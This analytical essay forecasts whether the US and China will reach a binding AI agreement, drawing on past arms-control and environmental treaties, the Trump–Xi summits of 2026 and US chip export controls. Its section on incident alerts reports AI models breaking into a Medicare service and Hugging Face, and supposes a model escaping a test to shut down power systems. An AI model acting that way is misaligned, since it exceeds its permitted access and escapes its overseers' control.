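On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting new, scheduled limits for developing countries, including China, in the same period. The negotiating mandate explicitly exempted developing countries from new limits, so the Senate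 was rejecting the treaty that diplomats were then drafting.

Although the resolution had no legal force and the senators gave up nothing by voting for it, they were telling the president how they would later vote on ratification. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Even if the five who missed the vote had all supported the treaty, 62 of the other 95 would have had to change their minds.

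The administration kept negotiating. In October, after President Clinton announced his negotiating position, a speech in the Congressional Record said it fell "woefully short" of the Senate's conditions. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December, and the American delegation included senators (Byrd 1998, *Global Climate Change*). The United States signed in November 1998, and the Heritage Foundation's *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* attacked the signing as a way around the Senate. Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate for approval, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. China joined but accepted no limit on its emissions. According to Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, the resolution influenced climate policy under three presidents.

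An American signature would normally be strong evidence that a treaty will bind the United States. In this case, the United States signed more than a year after the Senate had given much better evidence that the treaty would not bind it.

### Fissile material

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. In September 1993 President Clinton proposed a worldwide ban on producing it for weapons, and in December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by consensus. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for negotiating the ban. Diplomats call it the Shannon mandate, after the Canadian ambassador who worked it out.

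NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)* records several encouraging events since then, but formal negotiations have never begun. In 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, the Conference set up a committee, which lapsed the next year. In 2000 the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a goal of finishing within five years. The United States submitted a draft in 2006, and expert groups reported in 2015 and 2018. NTI labels the treaty "still being negotiated" but then explains that negotiations haven't started, so two forecasters could score a loosely worded signpost such as "treaty talks are under way" in opposite ways.

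The Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has repeatedly withheld its consent. India has a large stock of fissile material, and a ban on new production alone would make its advantage permanent. In 2025 Pakistan declared that the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility" and complained that the treaty's main advocates were states that would give up nothing under it. The complaint is self-serving but fair, because support for a ban means little coming from countries that already have all the plutonium they want. China may see American proposals to freeze AI development in much the same way.

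China's position on fissile material is less clear than Pakistan's. *Strat View* (2026), from the Pakistani research institute CISS, reports an American complaint that China is the only one of the five official nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons.

The Conference still meets. In 2024 it set up five subsidiary bodies to make progress on its whole agenda, a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Pakistan took over the presidency in August 2026. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reported that Pakistan's ambassador told members the rules were not to blame for the long impasse, comparing the Conference to a bus whose passengers can't agree where to go.

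### Signs against outcomes

The times in brackets show how long before the treaty each sign appeared.

| Sign | Test ban (signed August 1963) | Ozone (agreed September 1987) | Kyoto (never bound the US) | Fissile material (no treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US official calls for limits | Eisenhower, 1957 (6 years); Kennedy, June 1963 (8 weeks) | EPA head, 1986 (a year or more) | July 1996 | Clinton, September 1993 |
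| Official expert report | August 1958 (5 years) | 1982–83, pointing the other way; 1985 (2 years) | Yes | 2015 and 2018 |
| Formal talks, framework or mandate | October 1958 (nearly 5 years) | March 1985 (2½ years) | April 1995 | March 1995 |
| Restraint before any treaty | Test pause, 1958–61 (broke down 2 years before) | US aerosol ban, 1978 (9 years) | None comparable | Moratoria by four of the five official nuclear powers |
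| Alarming event | Cuban crisis, October 1962 (9 months) | Ozone hole, spring 1985 (over 2 years) | None comparable | Indian and Pakistani tests, 1998 |
| Someone able to block the treaty gives way | Khrushchev, July 1963 (5 weeks) | DuPont, September 1986 (1 year) | No; the Senate voted 95–0 against | No; Pakistan still objects |

The top three signs appeared in all four cases, so on this evidence their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Early restraint isn't much more informative. Alarming events are hard to interpret because they can help or hinder a treaty. The Cuban crisis helped the test ban, while the U-2 affair and the Berlin crisis had set it back.

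Only the last row separates the treaties from the failures, and it does so partly by definition, because governments reach agreement when the people who could stop them no longer do. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out who mattered. The row is useful only if the forecaster names the likely blocker in advance. That was possible in 1958, when everyone knew that the Soviets disliked inspections, and after July 1997, when the Senate had announced its conditions. It would have been harder to guess in 1980 that DuPont would matter so much.

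False alarms were common even in talks that eventually produced a treaty. At least nine encouraging events preceded the test ban: the pause of 1958, the Western offer of April 1959, the outline of 1960, Western and Soviet offers in the autumn of 1961, the Western drafts of August 1962, Khrushchev's letter that December, Kennedy's speech and the hotline. No treaty followed within a year of the first five, and the August 1962 drafts met that deadline by only about three weeks. With a five-year deadline, all nine would count as correct signals, so the false alarm rate depends on the deadline chosen. In the fissile material talks, every encouraging event since 1993 has so far been a false alarm.

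### Why four cases can't give a base rate

The success rate in the table is 50% only because two successes and two failures were chosen. Estimating a real base rate would require a list of every technology limit that governments seriously considered, including those abandoned before anyone wrote a mandate. The list would also include successes missing from the table, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China both ratified in April 1997.

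The sample is also too small to say much about any single sign. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the probability of something that happened *s* times in *n* cases as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If a sign appeared in both successes and neither failure, the rule gives it a probability of 3/4 when a treaty is coming and 1/4 when none is. That likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a forecast from 5% to about 14%. A perfect record over four cases therefore justifies only a moderate update, and even that is too large, because the rule assumes that nobody picked the cases or the signs after learning the outcomes.

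China did not accept a limit at the outset in any of these cases, which matters for the forecast here. It refused to sign the test ban, joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, had no emissions limit under Kyoto, and has no fissile material treaty to join.

### Is AI too different?

The obvious objection to these comparisons is that AI resembles neither nuclear testing nor CFCs. An atmospheric nuclear test can be detected from other continents, but a training run happens inside a building and produces no fallout. It is closer to an underground test, which may require on-site inspection to verify. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product with a few large producers, and DuPont could hope to sell the replacement. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, and a government that gives it up may lose military and economic power. AI also changes much faster than the diplomacy did. The ozone treaty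 came 13 years after the first hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer, while a new AI model can be out of date within months.

Most of these differences are reasons to start from a lower probability of agreement, but they don't show that a given sign means something different for AI. The Senate would vote on an AI treaty under the same two-thirds rule, and a resolution like Byrd–Hagel would be just as bad a sign. A state that fears being frozen in second place has much the same reason to refuse whether the treaty covers plutonium or computing power. The treaties on nuclear tests and refrigerants dealt with very different problems, yet each came after someone who could have stopped it changed position.

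The reply is weaker for signs that depend on the technology. DuPont's change of position is a poor guide to what an AI company's support would mean, unless that company also expects to make money under the rules. The 1963 method of banning only what each side can check from outside might carry over to AI, for example as a limit on the largest training runs. Such a limit would be easier to agree on, but developers could respond by getting more out of smaller runs, much as weapons designers kept testing underground.

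## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about AI accidents. Trump's Treasury Secretary says the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this limits the AI that either country's companies build.

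### The earlier talks

Xi and President Biden made the first leader-level agreement on AI in November 2023, when they met in California and decided that their officials should discuss AI risks. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. The officials had not held a second round of talks when Biden left office eight months later.

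In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their readouts, which counts in the agreement's favour, but neither gave up much by agreeing. The United States had already adopted the same position in 2022, and few governments would want a machine to make that decision anyway. The two sides set up no inspections and didn't go on to negotiate anything larger.

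The California promise led to a meeting within six months, but the two sides then had trouble meeting a second time.

### From Beijing to New York

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

The talks took four months to begin. On 20 September the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Most of the agenda was trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, with no details. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue and placed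 them under the existing bilateral mechanism for trade consultations.

Putting AI under the trade talks could help, because either government can offer a concession on tariffs in exchange for one on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks. The arrangement also links AI safety more closely to the dispute over chips, since one of Xi's main requests in September was for looser American chip controls.

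Washington has reasons to talk even if it never intends to accept limits. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials support the talks as a source of valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably learn something about the American side too. If both governments would hold the talks purely to gather information, the talks are only weak evidence that a treaty is likely.

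Trump and Xi also negotiated trade at these summits, which makes the trade talks a useful comparison for AI. In Beijing in May, they chartered a Board of Trade. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that by September the two sides had agreed on recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of goods in each direction. China also planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The two governments can evidently set quantities and dates when they are ready to commit, but on AI they agreed to "exchange views". Even the tariff cuts were still unfinished after Shenzhen, and the AI talks are at a much earlier stage.

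### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, and the Chinese government published its own within a day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts, which match closely but not exactly.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
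| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Keeps "AI" |

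Both accounts mention the channel and the dialogue, so neither government can easily claim later that the other invented them. The difference between "by" and "in" may come only from translation, but it could make it slightly easier for Washington to count an earlier or less formal conversation as the dialogue.

The last row is a minor example of why a commitment that appears in only one readout may not be shared. The White House announced that both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government then published its own text without it. The name matters little by itself, but if the Americans ever define "SI" as only the most advanced systems, the two governments would interpret the agreement's alert channel as covering different things.

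Trump's own remarks that week pointed away from any agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that at the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" he added. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Meanwhile, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

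The notification proposal deserves some weight even though the president seemed to contradict it. A government takes slightly more political risk when it publishes a commitment that clashes with its leader's rhetoric, because critics can quote one against the other, but the risk is still very small. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

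### What would set off an alert?

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know how the U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents would work. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after a report.

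Two recent incidents show why the reporting threshold matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen records tied to individual patients. The same summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A channel covering only incidents that harm the other country would not have required Washington to tell Beijing about either incident, while one covering every case in which a model breaks into a system would have required it to report both.

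With a narrow threshold, the two governments would warn each other only after the damage had crossed a border. With a broad one, each would regularly tell its main rival about failures at its own laboratories, and would need a way to make those laboratories report to it first. Agreeing to the broad threshold would therefore be much better evidence that both governments were prepared to accept obligations.

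According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If a model escaped from a test in Shanghai and shut down a power company's computers in Ohio, American officials would see an intrusion coming from China. A quick message from Beijing explaining the accident might calm them, but a government that had ordered an attack would send the same message. The channel would work much better if the sender could support its explanation with records the other side could check.

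The two countries also have a poor record of taking each other's calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. Setting up the channel is only weak evidence that a larger agreement will follow, as it was with the hotline of 1963. The first real warning sent through it would be stronger evidence, because the sender would be admitting a weakness.

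### Shenzhen

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the United States and China would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct way to report serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release safety checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary of the planned dialogue mentioned neither topic.

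At the gathering, the two presidents repeated their September positions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi wanted AI kept under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

Trump's repeated rejection of global rules should lower the forecast a little. He took this position at the United Nations, on the morning of the Washington talks and again in Shenzhen, and a president who was preparing the public for an agreement would probably have softened it by now. But discouraging statements don't bind him any more than encouraging ones do, so forecasters should treat both with the same care. He could dislike the United Nations and still sign a deal with China alone, or he could want a deal and act uninterested to get better terms.

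The most concrete news came the next day, when Bessent described the meeting on CNBC. He called Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions a major achievement. Judging by the quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his wording changed during the interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and finally said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

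These would be very different promises. If a general approved an attack and sent 200 drones that each picked their own targets, that approval would satisfy the last version. The first version might require a person to approve every target, which could change how both armies design their weapons.

If the weaker version is right, the understanding requires almost no change. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because an air strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

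The news also rests on Bessent's description. The Chinese magazine Caixin headlined its report of the meeting with Xi's broader idea that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. This is consistent with a military promise but does not amount to one. Forecasters should look for a sentence about military decisions that both governments have published in the same terms, as they did for nuclear weapons in 2024.

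### The missing November round

Both governments had said that the next exchange would come by or in November, but as of 17 November they had not announced a separate date. A week later, after the leaders had left Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the exchange only as scheduled for November. By 6 December neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place.

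One possible explanation is that the next exchange the White House mentioned was the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen itself, as The Korea Times understood it. If so, the White House can say it kept its promise, but the "dialogue" would be a topic at summits instead of a working negotiation among specialists. Another is that the officials met without announcing it.

Silence is therefore weaker evidence than a cancellation. Suppose a forecaster had thought in October that the round had an 80% chance of taking place if a binding agreement was coming and 60% if none was, and that one round in four would go unreported either way. The chance of hearing nothing is then

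$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.40$$

if an agreement is coming, and

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

if none is. The likelihood ratio is about 0.73, which lowers the illustrative forecast of 5% to 3.7%. An official statement that the round had not taken place would lower it to 2.6%, and a public report that it had would raise it to 6.6%.

The first set of talks, in 2023 and 2024, got as far as one meeting, and there is no public record so far of the second set getting further.

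### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating pace, and warns that this could threaten human survival. A LessWrong post that month, *Trump on superintelligence*, reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

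The essay carries some weight because it appeared in *Qiushi*, which Party officials read to learn which ideas are acceptable. An official in Beijing who wants limits on AI can now quote it in an argument with colleagues, which is more useful than quoting a speech to a foreign audience.

There are good reasons to doubt that the essay reflects a policy decision. An essay in a party journal doesn't oblige any ministry to act, and the party can publish a different view later. The warning would also suit a government that wanted to control its own companies more tightly, or to look more responsible than Washington, without accepting foreign inspection. China's leaders might believe the warning and still conclude that they must catch up first. Stronger evidence would be senior leaders repeating the warning and Chinese negotiators then proposing a limit on China's own laboratories.

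### A modest dialogue or a path to limits

Observers disagree about what the talks are for. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want a modest technical dialogue. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might hinder even that. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as central to their competition, which makes strong joint action very hard.

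Others want the talks to lead to obligations. In Caixin, Abiri points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. Bessent's expected agenda included safety checks before release, so the subject apparently remains open in Washington.

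Some of the most specific Chinese suggestions came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, in an article reprinted as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). People involved on the Chinese side told the account that the two countries would take up specific problems in November because time was short in September. The article proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which AI incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The article also calls for AI talks in which more countries have a voice.

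A penalty for failing to report would make reporting obligatory rather than voluntary. It is unclear whether Chinese negotiators asked for one or whether the idea was the account's own. The article is still useful to a forecaster because it lists points to look for in any later text.

Both camps could support the same first year of meetings, but they disagree about whether those meetings would lead to limits or replace them. In the test ban negotiations, the scientists' talks of 1958 helped, but the treaty came only after Khrushchev changed his position. Trump and Xi could hold a modest dialogue without giving up anything important, so it would be easier to start but weaker evidence that limits will follow. Abiri's proposal is a better test because it would require companies to check models before release, and those companies could object.

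### Weighing the record

The ratios below are rough judgements of how much each statement should change the forecast of a binding agreement.

| Statement | Cost | How specific it is | In both governments' accounts? | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Very low | One decision, with no checks | Yes | 1.1 |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Very low | A month for the next round | Yes, with small differences | 1.1 |
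| Incident channel, September 2026 | Low until someone uses it | No public threshold or staff | Yes | 1.2 |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Low in its weaker version | Either "any" decision or only "major" operations | Known from Bessent | 1.1 |
| Trump's rejection of global regulation, September and November 2026 | Low | Broad, and doesn't rule out a deal with China alone | Trump's own position | 0.9 |
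| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Low | Clear about the danger | Chinese only | 1.1 |

These ratios overlap, because a general improvement in relations between Trump and Xi would explain most of the encouraging rows. For 2026 as a whole, a ratio of about 1.3 seems generous enough and would raise the forecast from 5% to just over 6%. The apparent silence about the November round would then lower it to slightly below 5%.

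### What to watch next

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce as unfinished business for them to address there. AI is not on that list, so an official summary with no new AI commitment should hardly change the forecast. A substantial AI text should change it more, because it would be more surprising.

The strongest evidence that this process could realistically produce soon would be written rules for reporting AI incidents, published by both governments in matching words. The rules would have to define a reportable incident, set a deadline and name the offices responsible, and each government would have to require its own AI companies to comply. If such rules had a 30% chance of appearing by the end of June 2027 if an agreement were coming, and a 5% chance otherwise, their publication would raise a 5%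 forecast of an agreement to 24%. If they did not appear, the forecast would fall only to about 3.7%, because most ways of reaching an agreement would probably take longer than that.

The clearest sign of a stall would be no confirmed second round, and no date for one, by the end of March 2027. About six months would have passed since New York, and the new dialogue would look very much like the Geneva talks. If the chance of such a gap is 15% when an agreement is coming and 50% when one is not, the gap would lower the forecast from 5% to about 1.6%. This would replace the smaller reduction for November's silence, since both would reflect the same missing meeting. Friendly remarks in Miami about human control of AI would not make up for that missing meeting.

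## US controls on chip exports to China

Changes to US chip controls are a poor guide to whether an AI agreement is likely, even though they cost somebody money and speeches do not. The United States has tightened its controls every year since 2022, whether or not it was talking to China about AI, and has loosened them mostly for commercial reasons or to settle trade disputes. The forecast therefore should not have dropped sharply on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries.

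### From the first rule to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions for China that exchanged data more slowly.

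A second rule closed that gap in October 2023. According to the National Law Review (2023), BIS dropped connection speed as a test and added a limit on "performance density", or processing power per unit of chip area. BIS measures processing power by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92 per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400 and a density low enough to stay within the limits.

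The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule extended export licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, and most companies had until 15 May to comply (Hogan Lovells, 2025). Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025, the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. It reversed the decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese magnets made from rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

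### The H200 that China was slow to buy

In December 2025 Trump cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers. The chip has the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule that followed on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but now it would judge each application separately. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

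The US approved about ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but China held up the deliveries. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let in limited numbers under its own import licences. Each buyer had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

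Sales then rose and stopped within a few months. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price, so Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales.

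Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina in May that Beijing was divided between China's leading AI companies, which wanted the computing power, and security officials, who would tolerate American chips only for a short time, until Chinese ones could replace them. She suggested watching actual shipments to see which side was winning. By that test the security officials were ahead in November, although the deliveries since August suggest that the companies had also got some of what they wanted.

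A US export licence shows only that the US government is willing to allow sales. The January rule did not lead to a large increase in China's computing power for at least six months.

### The rules of November 2026

Before November, Chinese companies could legally rent access abroad to chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time on Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia.

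The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Large AI developers use far more than this, so the rule will affect serious training runs but not small customers. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so operators can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the work among sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

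A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

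The Commerce Department issued the rule but didn't write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen such a case. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also takes part in the AI dialogue with China, so the restrictions can't easily be explained as a hostile department's attempt to wreck a dialogue it had no part in.

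### Testing the barometer

If chip controls tracked the prospects for an agreement, the United States would have loosened them around the times the leaders made progress on AI and tightened them when talks stalled.

| Change in chip controls | Direction | Nearest AI step between the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: performance density rule | Tighter | Agreement to hold AI talks, four weeks later |
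| December 2024: limits on fast memory for AI chips | Tighter | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons, two weeks earlier |
| July 2025: H20 sales resume | Looser | None for ten months |
| January 2026: H200 licensing begins | Looser | Agreement to start new AI talks, four months later |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter in practice | The same agreement, earlier that month |
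| 16 November 2026: remote access rule | Tighter | Shenzhen meeting, three days later |

All four times the US tightened the controls, it did so within about a month of a leaders' meeting that dealt with AI. Neither of the two times it loosened them was that close to such a meeting. The October 2023 rule took effect within two days of Biden and Xi's meeting in California. The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

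These six cases don't establish that tightening predicts progress, because they are few and BIS changes its rules so often that almost any summit will fall close to a change. More capable models may also contribute to both tightening and progress, by making Washington more anxious to keep chips from China and both governments more willing to discuss accidents. Lee and Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, both told DigiChina that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had raised interest in AI safety talks before the Beijing summit. Triolo wanted Washington to respond with guardrails and crisis channels rather than more export controls alone, but a government can easily do both.

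BIS tightened the controls in all five calendar years from 2022 to 2026, none of which had an agreement. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that it will tighten them in a given year if no agreement is coming. There is no base rate for the case where one is coming, so the 75% used here is an assumption. With these probabilities, a year with a tightening has a likelihood ratio of 0.875 and lowers a 5% forecast of an agreement to 4.4%. A year without a tightening has a ratio of 1.75 and raises the same 5% forecast to 8.4%.

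The absence of new controls is more informative than their introduction, but it can have causes unrelated to an AI treaty. The United States introduced no major new chip restrictions in the six months after October 2025, when Trump and Xi made a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. Fear of losing access to Chinese rare earths explains that pause at least as well as interest in a treaty does.

### Does loosening show a thaw?

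Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, told DigiChina that the H200 decision was part of six months of mutual de-escalation, in which China also suspended controls on rare earths. Better relations overall could help AI diplomacy, since the two governments are unlikely to accept each other's inspectors while they are cutting off each other's supplies. On this reading, the January 2026 rule was an early sign of the AI talks that the leaders agreed to in May.

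But Nvidia also wanted the sales, and Huang had lobbied for them for months. The US government stood to gain up to $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, because the arrangement put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. A government with no interest in limiting AI would also accept that money, so permission to sell the H200 is weak evidence that the US government wants to limit AI.

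The evidence for a trade involving rare earths is stronger, because the two governments have matched the dates of their measures. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, under the "affiliates rule". China expanded its rare earth controls the next month. After the Busan truce, Washington suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its new controls for about a year. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that the United States had extended its suspension to 10 January 2027. Two days later China announced a two-month extension of its own, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

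These exchanges show that the two governments can trade one control for another and keep to a schedule. This is useful evidence about how an AI bargain might work, but neither government has asked for an AI commitment in return, so a further two-month extension in January should barely change the forecast of an AI agreement.

### Does tightening show hostility?

China's foreign ministry called the November rule's restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Triolo had warned in May that every control invites retaliation and makes things worse for companies and allies.

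China's actions were milder than its words. Xi met Trump two days later, and within a week of the rule China had extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Restricting those minerals would have been an obvious way to retaliate. China may be saving that option for later, but this was a good opportunity to end the truce over chips if it had wanted to.

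American politics explains much of the rule's timing. Huang resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. The scandal probably hastened a measure that was coming anyway, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as long-awaited, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access.

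Trump's explanation for a delayed export control gives some support to treating these controls as a barometer of US-China relations. Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, good relations can delay a control, and a new control may show that officials have become less worried about offending Beijing. However, the relationship they were protecting was mainly about trade.

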